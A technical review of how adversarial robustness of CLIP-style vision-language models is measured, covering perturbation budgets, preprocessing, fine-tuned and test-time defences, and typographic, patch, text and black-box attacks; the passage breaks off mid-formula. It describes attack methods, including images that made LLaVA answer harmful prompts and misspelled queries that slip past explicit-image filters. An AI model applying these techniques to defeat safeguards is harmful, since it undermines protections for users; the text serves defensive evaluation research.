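According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA paper trained CLIP only with a two-step attack at a budget of 1/255. Later papers mostly adopted this budget to stay comparable. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for example, trains at 1/255 unless it specifies otherwise. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objected early on that the TeCoA paper had shown the method to work only under "extremely tiny adversarial noise".

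Schlarmann and colleagues used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They describe 4/255 as standard for ImageNet, and they added 2/255 because training at the smaller budget keeps clean accuracy closer to the original CLIP's and still gives some robustness at 4/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* follows them in using 2/255 for the stronger of its two settings. Recent tests of test-time defences often use 4/255, including those in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026).

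The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 appears mainly in tests on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues follow RobustBench in using 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 4/255 on ImageNet, so a single paper can test the same defence at two budgets.

The usual argument for small budgets is that people shouldn't notice the change. Schlarmann and colleagues call changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think that a user who pays close attention could notice 4/255. *When CLIP Sees More* presents a defence that itself changes images by up to 8/255, and concludes from example images that nobody can tell the results from the originals. Visibility also varies with the picture, since the same noise stands out more in a clear sky than in a hedge.

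A perturbation budget is reasonable only for a particular attacker. Someone who plants a manipulated picture on a website to deceive other people's AI systems wants it to look normal. A user who uploads a picture to make a chatbot answer a harmful question doesn't need to hide the manipulation, and Schlarmann and colleagues tested attacks of this kind at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. Choosing a budget because earlier papers used it can hide this dependence on the attacker.

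### Image size and preprocessing

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so testers enlarge them to 224 by 224 for CLIP's encoder, which gives each image 49 times as many pixels. Testers can let the attacker change either version. If a paper gives only the dataset and the budget, readers can't tell which version the attacker changed.

Suppose the program enlarges the image by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. An attacker who changes the small image chooses one value per colour for the whole block, while an attacker who changes the enlarged image chooses 49. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, both can produce a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.52 in the enlarged image. But the second attacker can make any change the first can, and can also vary the change within a block. The best attack on the enlarged image is therefore at least as strong, and a test on the small image can make the same model look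 more robust. This holds for any enlargement that copies or averages neighbouring values. It holds only approximately for bicubic interpolation, CLIP's standard method, which can slightly overshoot the original values.

The same ℓ2 budget can be stricter for the enlarged image than for the small one. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel 49 times multiplies the ℓ2 size of a change by seven, so a change of size 0.5 in the small image grows to 3.5 and exceeds a budget of 0.5 applied after enlargement. Spread evenly over all pixel values, a budget of 0.5 allows about 2.3 colour levels per value in the small image but only a third of a level in the enlarged one.

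The right choice depends on what the attacker controls. If a system accepts only 32-by-32 files, the attacker has to change the small image. If it accepts any size, the attacker can submit an image already 224 pixels wide, and the program will leave its fine patterns intact.

Normalisation creates a similar ambiguity. After resizing, CLIP's preprocessing subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27, which stretches the scale by a factor of about 3.7. A tester who applies a budget of 4/255 to the stretched values allows a change of only about 1/255 on the original colour scale. The attack is then much weaker than the stated budget suggests, which makes the defence look better. *When CLIP Sees More* avoids this by defining its budget on values between 0 and 1. It also calls these values "normalized", but only because the colour levels have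 been divided by 255, so readers can't tell from the word alone which scale a paper used.

Saving an attacked image can change it again, because an ordinary image file stores only whole colour levels. With a budget of 1/255, each saved value has at most three options, which are the original level, one level higher or one level lower. An attack that relies on changes of a fraction of a level may therefore stop working once the image is saved. This rounding matters less at larger budgets.

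### Fine-tuned encoders at 2/255 and 4/255

Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of undefended CLIP, TeCoA and FARE on 13 datasets. They call their attack AutoAttack but ran only its APGD attacks, for 100 steps each. Undefended CLIP already averages 0.0% at 2/255, so 4/255 can't lower its accuracy any further. TeCoA falls from 42.3% at 2/255 to 31.9% at 4/255, and FARE falls from 45.9% to 32.4%, which shrinks FARE's lead from 3.6 points to 0.5. These figures hardly confirm earlier results independently, since the TeCoA row matches that of Schlarmann and colleagues to the decimal on all 13 datasets and the FARE row differs on only a few.

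The drop in accuracy varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as "ship" and "horse", TeCoA's accuracy drops only from 86.7% to 74.3%. On a dataset of car models, it falls by more than half, from 17.9% to 8.4%. The same budget can be much more severe when the classes are similar, since the true class then usually has a smaller lead over the others.

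Zhang and colleagues tested only encoders trained at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues trained an encoder with each method at each budget, then tested all four encoders at both budgets. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, in percent.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
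| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 has higher robust accuracy than the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 when both are tested at 2/255 (43.1% vs. 42.3%), but lower when both are tested at 4/255 (20.5% vs. 31.9%). FARE's clean accuracy is also almost 13 points higher, so a reader who saw only the test at 2/255 would choose FARE.

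The lead of 0.8 points at 2/255 is small enough that a different sample of test images might remove it. The reversal is clearer on individual datasets. On car models, FARE leads by 26.0% to 17.9% at 2/255 but trails by 4.8% to 8.4% at 4/255. On flowers, it leads by 31.2% to 24.1% at 2/255 and trails by 7.1% to 12.4% at 4/255. One plausible reason is that FARE trained at 2/255 gives the true class a larger margin on unfamiliar classes, but this margin shrinks faster as the image is changed. The larger margin then helps most at small budgets, because the effect of the faster shrinking grows with the budget.

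### When training and test budgets differ

Training at the test budget often gives the best robust accuracy at that budget, as it does for TeCoA in the table above. With FARE, however, the encoder trained at 4/255 is more robust at both test budgets, while the one trained at 2/255 has six points higher clean accuracy. But when Schlarmann and colleagues used the same two FARE encoders in OpenFlamingo, each did better than the other at the budget it was trained at. On average over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, the encoder trained at 2/255 scored 19.7 at 2/255 and 11.9 at 4/255, while the encoder trained at 4/255 scored 18.4 and 14.3.

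The gap between the training and attack budgets is larger in many other tests, where an encoder trained at 1/255 is attacked at 4/255. *When CLIP Sees More* lists results from the evaluation of the test-time defence TTC for the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder on five datasets. All figures are percentages, and all robust accuracies are for a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255.

| Method | Clean, trained at 1/255 | Clean, trained at 4/255 | Robust, trained at 1/255 | Robust, trained at 4/255 |
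|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.77 | 47.77 | 9.47 | 12.95 |
| PMG-AFT | 53.29 | 50.79 | 11.41 | 15.14 |
| FARE | 59.08 | 57.75 | 3.35 | 6.53 |

Training at the larger budget adds between three and four points of robust accuracy to each method, which nearly doubles FARE's score. Testing encoders trained at 1/255 against attacks at 4/255 therefore understates how much robustness fine-tuning can provide. Even with the larger training budget, though, none of these encoders gets above about 15%.

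*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) lists only 2.31% for TeCoA at 4/255, averaged over 15 datasets after training on TinyImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA encoder reaches 31.9% at the same training and test budgets, so the training budget doesn't explain the gap. Both evaluations used 100 attack steps, so the length of the search is an unlikely cause. The encoders, training images, test datasets and training procedures vary between these papers. For example, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* replaced TeCoA's original two attack steps and ten rounds of training with ten steps and two rounds, because Schlarmann and colleagues had got better results that way. A defence's name and a test budget are therefore not enough to predict its accuracy, even roughly.

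*TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make an encoder trained at 1/255 withstand larger budgets. It measures how much the true class's score drops relative to its strongest rival's when the budget grows from 1/255 to 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and finds that this drop stays fairly stable throughout training. It also proves that, for a sufficiently smooth encoder, the drop is roughly proportional to the increase in the budget, with an error that grows with the squares of the two budgets. The training loss therefore requires the true class to score higher than easily confused classes by a set margin on images attacked at 1/255, which should offset part of the drop under a larger budget.

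Ma and colleagues report that their method beats TeCoA under PGD by 4.69 points at 1/255 and by 13.30 points at 8/255. Its advantage over PMG-AFT grows from 2.80 to 16.22 points. All the methods were trained on TinyImageNet with matched settings, so a larger training budget doesn't explain these gains. Testing only at 1/255 would have missed most of the improvement.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* tests each encoder at the budget it was trained on, from 1/255 to 4/255. This compares training methods fairly, but each point on the resulting curve belongs to a different encoder. A user has to pick one encoder before knowing which budget an attacker will use, so testing a single encoder at several budgets is more informative for that user.

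How far protection extends beyond the training budget also depends on the attacker's goal. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer 40 harmful prompts by adding a manipulated image. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA answered 12 prompts when the image was unchanged, 24 when the attack was allowed 16/255, and 28 at 32/255. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it answered 13, 15 and 16, and the number rose to 23 only at 64/255. The attack therefore had almost no effect at eight times the training budget, although the same encoder classifies only a third of images correctly under attack at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

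### Test-time defences from 1/255 to 32/255

Test-time defences don't train on attacked images, but many have settings that suit some budgets better than others. TTC's gate, for example, relies on how far added noise moves the embedding. *When CLIP Sees More* measured this movement at several budgets and found no steady trend. On ImageNet-Sketch, the movement rises between 1/255 and 4/255 and falls at 8/255, so a fixed threshold that detects an attack at one budget can miss it at another.

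Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found a similar problem in defences that correct the embedding. These defences add random noise to several copies of the image, average the copies' embeddings, and move the original embedding towards that average and beyond it. Weak attacks need little noise and strong ones need more, while too much noise reduces clean accuracy. ReACT-CLIP therefore chooses the amount separately for each image:

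1. It adds weak noise to one copy and stronger noise to another, and measures how far each embedding moves from the original, giving the distances $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$.
2. It computes the relative increase, $r = (d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}})/d_{\text{low}}$, which tends to grow with the attack's budget.
3. It sets the standard deviation of the noise to $0.03 + 0.042\,r$ and averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies.
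4. Its gate adds $r$ to a measure of how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is slightly moved, blurred or recoloured. If the sum is at least 0.7, the defence moves the embedding twice the distance to the average, and otherwise it leaves the embedding alone.

The next table shows the average accuracy, in percent, that Malik and colleagues measured over 12 datasets for ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD. DOC comes from *Diversifying Counterattacks* and MAC from *When CLIP Sees More*. DOC, MAC and TTC change the pixels to counteract the attack. AOM and DefendCLIP correct the embedding with a fixed amount of noise, but only DefendCLIP has a gate.

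| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TeCoA | 43.15 | 26.40 | 4.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| FARE | 54.41 | 22.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
| DOC | 62.87 | 43.65 | 32.44 | 9.77 | 2.08 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
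| DefendCLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays near 60% for changes of up to 16/255, while every other defence loses most of its accuracy. Malik and colleagues report that it also remains stable at 24/255 and 32/255, where the others continue to decline. In these tests, they left images that plain CLIP already misclassified unchanged. For the rest, they computed each attack on plain CLIP, without using the defence, and then passed the finished image through it. They argue that this setting is realistic because an attacker may have the public CLIP model without knowing what a user has added to it. The results therefore don't show how ReACT-CLIP would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

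The low scores of TeCoA and FARE suggest that these encoders faced attacks computed on their own weights. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images computed on the original CLIP encoder to attack LLaVA and OpenFlamingo no longer worked once a fine-tuned encoder replaced it. If the attacks on TeCoA and FARE did use their own weights, the table compares fine-tuned encoders under a white-box attack with test-time defences under an uninformed one, and the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of which is more robust.

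Some of the scores also can't be tight bounds, because each budget permits every change that a smaller one does. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 may submit the image from the 1/255 attack, so MAC's accuracy at 4/255 is at most 23.72%, well below the 33.29% in the table. Likewise, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is at most 58.47% at every larger budget. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so AOM's accuracy at 1/255 can't exceed its clean accuracy of 50.60%. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, MAC scores 31.3% on aircraft photographs under attack and 28.0% without one, which *When CLIP Sees More* presents as a sign of exceptional robustness. An accuracy that stays flat or rises as the budget grows is a reason to suspect that the attack is too weak.

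The test design also somewhat favoured ReACT-CLIP's noise formula. Malik and colleagues fitted the formula to Caltech256 images attacked with ten-step PGD at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The table uses the same attack and budgets, and Caltech256 is one of the 12 datasets. This overlap probably explains little of the result, because ReACT-CLIP still scored between 57.85% and 60.84% under AutoAttack at the same four budgets on nine datasets that exclude Caltech256. Those attacks were also computed without the defence.

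## Attacks through text, written words and patches

An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas a note stuck on an object changes a few pixels a great deal. If the note covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image and changes each value there by half the colour scale, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 43, seven times the maximum at 4/255. Robust accuracy at 4/255 therefore gives no bound on accuracy against the note. New defences for CLIP still often define the attacker by an ℓ∞ bound, as *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) does.

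Other attacks need different limits, and some suit retrieval better than classification. In retrieval, CLIP ranks images by their similarity to a sentence, or sentences by their similarity to an image.

| Attack | Limit that replaces ε | Zero-shot classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic | Choice of word, its size, position and number of copies | Fits | Fits |
| Patch | Area and position of the changed region | Fits | Fits |
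| Text | Number of changed characters or words | Fits only if the attacker can edit the class names | Fits, because users supply text |
| Joint | One limit for the image and one for the text | Fits only if the attacker can edit the class names | Fits if the attacker controls both |

### Written words in the picture

A typographic attack puts a misleading word into the picture, such as "taxi" on a note beside a clock. CLIP recognises written words as well as objects, so the word moves the image's embedding towards sentences about taxis. The attacker needs no gradients and only has to guess a name on the class list. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) credits Gabriel Goh and colleagues with first describing the effect in 2021, and uses printed stickers to test it on a household robot that runs CLIP.

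Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. For every image in the ImageNet validation set and the CIFAR-10 test set, they picked a wrong class at random and wrote its name on the image in a fixed font. They used eight random positions for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10, and called the resulting datasets ImageNet-T and CIFAR-10-T. The table shows accuracy and, under "word wins", the share of images the model assigned to the written class, both in percent.

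| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-T | Word wins | CIFAR-10-T | Word wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet101 | 62.32 | 25.25 | 37.76 | 1.61 | 97.97 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.40 | 45.06 | 13.07 | 17.08 | 77.47 |
| Ordinary ResNet101 | 76.20 | 69.70 | 0.03 | 27.03 | 6.49 |

CIFAR-10-T measures two effects at once, because the added writing can both mislead a model that reads it and hide part of the picture. The ordinary classifier, which never learned from captions, misclassifies 73% of the images. It assigns 6.49% of the images to the written class, less than the roughly 8% each wrong class would get if the errors were spread evenly, so it isn't reading the word. It probably fails because the writing hides much of such a small picture. Nearly all of CLIP's errors, however, go to the written class.

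A random word also makes a weak attack. *Less is More* (2023) instead writes the class name that CLIP most often confuses with the true one. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could try all nine wrong names on each image and keep any that works.

Later tests use photographs of real notes. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of objects next to a handwritten sticky note, with 660 different objects and 206 attack words. It also includes a clean version of each photograph, with the writing covered in the note's own colour, and a synthetic version, with the word added back in a computer font. CLIP had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with the computer font. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.14% to 40.14% with handwriting, below the 50% expected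 from guessing.

These scores aren't comparable with those on ImageNet-T, because choosing between only two labels is much easier. Adding classes to these two labels could only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Westerhoff's team also compared the two kinds of writing image by image, averaging over the models with more than 90% clean accuracy. These models resisted the handwriting on about 69% of images, the computer font on 57%, and both on 56%, so an attacker who can print a label gains little from also trying handwriting. Accuracy fell as the note's area grew, so a typographic result is incomplete without the size of the writing, just as a PGD result is incomplete without ε.

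Scores also depend on the training data. On the handwritten notes, ViT-B/16 models from OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP, scored between 68.39% and 91.82% with different training sets. The low scores of OpenAI's original models, which Wang, Jia and colleagues tested, therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of CLIP models.

### Defences against written words

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) learns an extra token that goes before the class name in each sentence. More recent defences change the image encoder instead. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads that pass written words on to the final embedding. An attention head is a small part of the encoder that decides which regions of the image to draw information from. Their method has three steps:

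1. It adds words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measures how much of each head's attention falls on them.
2. It switches off heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, and skips any head whose removal doesn't improve accuracy on attacked images.
3. It stops before clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has dropped by one point, or after ten skips in a row.

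At most 10.1% of the heads are switched off. On a version of ImageNet-100 with added words, accuracy rises by 16.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches for such heads without class labels. One version of the search looks for heads that respond to visually unrelated images, which often have only writing in common. The other looks for heads that depend on the regions containing text. The next table gives the results in percent, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are sets of photographs with misleading words.

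| Defence | Clean, ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify, matched test | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Dyslexify, original report | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Liu, unrelated images | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu, text regions | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The newer method's lead depends on which Dyslexify results it is compared with. Against the originally reported figures, for which Dyslexify had more data, the lead on RTA-100 shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.3, and the lead on PAINT disappears. PAINT has only 110 images, so a single image changes a model's score by almost a point. The lead on Disentangling is larger, but that set has only 180 images, with 20 objects and eight attack words.

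Liu and colleagues also tested a gate that switches off a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. For the "unrelated images" version, the gate cuts the loss of clean accuracy from 1.0 to 0.2 points but lowers accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

Both papers test their defences on fixed sets of attacked images. Hufe and colleagues call an adaptive evaluation "not feasible" because typographic attacks aren't differentiable. That rules out a direct gradient search over words, but an attacker can still try different words, sizes and positions on the defended model and keep the most damaging combination. Trying 99 wrong class names in ten positions takes 990 attempts per image. The accuracies in the table are therefore probably loose upper bounds.

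Defences against small pixel changes may offer little protection here. FARE trains the model to match the original CLIP's embedding, which already includes the error if the picture contains the word "taxi". TTC's corrections of up to 4/255 are too small to erase dark writing. There seem to be no direct tests of these defences on typographic images. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare their method only with Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify.

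### Patches

A patch attack replaces a small region with any pattern the attacker likes. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), a paper on image classifiers in general, lets the attacker put the patch anywhere and sets no limit on how far its pixels change. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and a pattern $p$, the attacked image is

$$z = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \le a$$

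where $N$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the largest share that the attacker may replace, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can still use PGD, but each step changes only the pattern, and the projection only keeps its values on the colour scale.

A tester has to state the patch's position as well as its area. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of CLIP's usual input and fits in 37,249 positions, so a test that always uses the same corner may miss positions where the attack would work. The best patch is at least as strong as the best written word of the same area, because the attacker could use a picture of that word as the patch. Accuracy against words on a sticker is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against patches of the same size and in the same positions.

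Patches suit zero-shot classification because the attacker changes only the image, and people can print them as stickers. Published results for CLIP also cover retrieval. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) computes a single patch for use on many images and tests it in three configurations. For ViT-B/16, two of them reduce recall@1, the share of queries for which a correct match ranks first, to 0.1% or less in both text and image retrieval. The third leaves it at 25.92% in image retrieval. A weak result from one patch attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust to patches.

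Some defences detect the patch itself. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchZero, which detects suspicious pixels and replaces them with the average colour. It relies on the patch looking unlike the rest of the picture, so it is not designed for an attacker who spreads faint noise over the whole image.

### Changes to the text

An attacker can also alter a sentence that goes into CLIP's text encoder. The usual limit is the Levenshtein distance $k$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original sentence into the altered one. Researchers count edits to either characters or tokens, the words and word fragments that a text encoder processes. Replacing whole words often changes the sentence's meaning, which may change the correct answer. Changing a single character can do the same, as when "cat" becomes "car",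 so some tests forbid changes that create new English words.

The search space is much smaller for text than for pixels. With 26 letters and a space, "a photo of a cat" has fewer than 900 variants at a distance of one. A tester can try them all and measure exact accuracy at $k = 1$ instead of an upper bound. Longer texts and larger distances soon make this too slow.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, carried FARE's idea over to the text encoder. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), trains the encoder to keep the embedding of an altered sentence $S'$ close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered sentence $S$:

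$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_S \Big[\max_{d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k} \|\psi_\theta(S') - \psi_{\text{orig}}(S)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The training attack first tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This takes 3.23 seconds for 128 sentences, while Charmer-20, a stronger attack, takes 118.19 seconds. After one round of training, the two attacks gave almost the same robust accuracy (59.80% and 60.17%) on AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic.

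Abad Rocamora and colleagues then combined robust and ordinary encoders for ViT-L/14. They attacked ImageNet images with two APGD attacks at 2/255, and AG-News texts with Charmer-20 at a distance of one character. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
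| FARE | Original | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

FARE, a defence against small pixel changes, does not protect against these text attacks. Robust accuracy on the news texts is 44.5% with FARE and 44.7% without it, even though clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher with FARE. On a larger model, ViT-g/14, FARE lowers robust accuracy from 35.8% to 32.9%. LEAF likewise does not protect against pixel changes.

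LEAF's training attack must not create new English words. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for FARE alone. A likely reason is that the encoder learned to treat similarly spelled class names as the same.

LEAF's gains matter little in ordinary zero-shot classification, because the defender writes the class names and an outsider can't alter them. Text attacks are more realistic in retrieval, where users type the queries. A user might misspell a query to get past a filter for explicit images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues altered 1,000 queries on COCO to bring their embeddings closer to that of an unrelated text. With the original ViT-L/14, recall@1 fell from 49.11% to 37.31% after one changed character and to 30.66% after two. With robust encoders for both images and text, it fell from 48.71% to 45.06% after one and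 to 40.22% after two. An attacker who only wants the search to fail doesn't have to aim at a particular text, so an untargeted attack might lower recall further.

### Image and text together

A joint attack changes both the image and the text, each within its own limit, such as 2/255 for the image and one character for the text. It is at least as strong as either attack alone, because the attacker may leave the image or the text unchanged. It can also succeed where both fail separately. Suppose the correct match leads by 0.05 in cosine similarity, and each attack alone can reduce that lead by about 0.03. Neither attack can eliminate the lead alone, but the two together can if their effects roughly add up.

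When the class names are fixed, a joint attack on image and text reduces to an attack on the image. A joint attack is more realistic in a search engine where a seller uploads both a product's photo and its description. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their two encoders separately and note that jointly optimised attacks might still succeed, but they did not test any. Their accuracies of 46.0% on attacked images and 63.2% on attacked texts come from different datasets, so they can't be combined to estimate accuracy under a joint attack.

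## What the attacker knows of the model and the prompts

An attacker who runs PGD with the cross-entropy loss needs CLIP's weights, the list of classes and the prompts that the user wrote for each class. Real attackers often have less. Someone who uploads a picture to a photo service may see only the label it returns, and someone who plants a picture on a website may not see any of the model's output.

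### Five levels of access

| Access to the classifier | What the attacker can compute | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and prompts | The loss for the true class and its exact gradient | PGD, APGD |
| Weights but not prompts | Image embeddings and their gradients, but class scores only for guessed sentences | Label-free attack, or PGD with a guessed template |
| Output scores | The loss for each submitted image, without its gradient | Square Attack |
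| Final label only | Whether CLIP misclassifies a submitted image | Search along the border between two classes |
| None | Losses and gradients of some other model | Transfer attack |

An attacker in the first row can run the whole classifier on their own computer and imitate every attack in the rows below. Accuracy under a less informed attacker is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best white-box attack, though often a loose one. The second and third rows can't be ranked this way, because an attacker with the weights has gradients but must guess the prompts, while an attacker with the scores sees the effect of the real prompts but has no gradients. An attacker with both the weights and the scores can do more than an attacker with only one of them.

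The word "black-box" can refer to any of the last three rows. *TAPT* describes black-box attackers as limited to querying the model's outputs, but its black-box test uses DI, an attack that sends no queries. DI computes gradients on another model and randomly resizes the image at each step to make the result depend less on that model's details. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) count both query attacks and transfer attacks as black-box. They consider transfer attacks more practical because sending many queries is expensive and looks suspicious.

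### Attackers who lack the prompts

Anyone can download CLIP's weights, but users write their own class sentences, which may be the only secret part of the system. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, made this the basis of a defence called AdvPT. Their attacker knows the weights of both encoders, but can't change the text and knows nothing of the prompt tuning. AdvPT works in three steps:

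1. It attacks each training image once, using ten-step PGD at 8/255 and a loss that moves the image's embedding away from its original position.
2. It stores the embeddings of the attacked images. The image encoder stays as it was, so these embeddings never need updating.
3. It puts 32 learned vectors in front of each class name and adjusts them until the stored embeddings match the right classes.

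Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT against a longer version of the same attack (PGD-40 at 16/255) and against RAP, a transfer attack that they computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier unrelated to CLIP. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over their eight datasets.

| Encoder | Prompt | Clean | PGD-40 | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Hand-written | 66.8 | 13.6 | 50.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | AdvPT | 77.0 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
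| ViT-L/14 | Hand-written | 73.7 | 29.9 | 61.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | AdvPT | 84.3 | 52.2 | 72.1 |

AdvPT learns from labelled images of each dataset, so this isn't a zero-shot test, and the labels probably explain much of the gain in clean accuracy. The gain under RAP is about the same size, between 9 and 11 points for both encoders, so the transfer test gives little sign of added robustness. The gain under PGD-40 is more than twice as large.

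This PGD attack uses no sentences, so both prompts are tested on essentially the same attacked images. Another test in the same paper shows that the attacker's ignorance of the prompt can't fully explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that replaces the class sentences with weights learned from image embeddings. The attack didn't use those weights either, yet on ViT-B/16 the probe's accuracy fell to between 4.1% and 13.8% on seven datasets. AdvPT's prompts seem to help because they are trained to fit where this kind of attack moves the embeddings.

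That advantage may not carry over to an attack with a different loss. Zhang and colleagues also aimed AutoAttack at the match between images and sentences. Undefended CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.0% on every dataset, even with ViT-L/14, which had kept 29.9% under PGD-40. AdvPT's accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 29.5%, depending on the dataset and encoder. Under the paper's threat model, AutoAttack could have used only hand-written sentences. An attacker who also had the learned vectors could do at least as well, because they could still use the hand-written sentences.

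### How much the right prompt helps

*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, which introduced a method called APT, found that the prompt affects the strength of both the attack and the defence. The geometry of the embeddings explains why it matters to the attacker. Let $u$ be the difference between the embeddings of the user's sentences for "dog" and "cat", each scaled to length 1, and let $u'$ be the same difference for the attacker's guessed sentences. If the attack moves the image's scaled embedding a small distance $d$ in the direction of $u'$, the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks by about

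$$d\,\|u\|\cos(u,u')$$

If the lead is 0.05 and $u$ has a length of 0.5, an attacker who uses the user's own sentences has to move the embedding by 0.1. With guessed sentences for which the cosine is 0.5, the distance doubles to 0.2. A budget that allows a movement of 0.15 is therefore enough only with the user's sentences, while one that allows 0.3 is enough with either set. Keeping the prompt secret thus helps most when an attack with the right prompt would only just succeed. The attacker can also hedge by averaging the loss over many plausible templates.

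Later papers on learned prompts tend to give the attacker more knowledge. In *MoAPT* (2025), which learns several prompts and weights them separately for each image, the attacker knows every parameter, including the prompts, but can change only the image. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and calls it the strongest test for this type of defence. Its defence uses the class sentences to generate extra input for the image encoder, then adjusts the sentences to fit the image.

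Liu and colleagues report robust accuracies on ImageNet of 13.6% to 22.4% for four earlier prompt-learning methods, and 58.4% for their own, under ten-step PGD at 1/255. AdvPT with ViT-B/16 kept 19.9% on ImageNet when the attacker used no text, about the same as the earlier methods, although the budget was sixteen times as large (16/255). The two papers test different defences in different setups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the prompt secret. But it does show that ranking prompt defences by budget and accuracy alone would be misleading.

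A secret prompt may also leak through the classifier's answers. Let $w_k$ be the embedding of the user's sentence for class $k$, scaled to length 1. CLIP's formula for the probabilities then gives

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_j} = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}\cdot\frac{w_k-w_j}{\tau}$$

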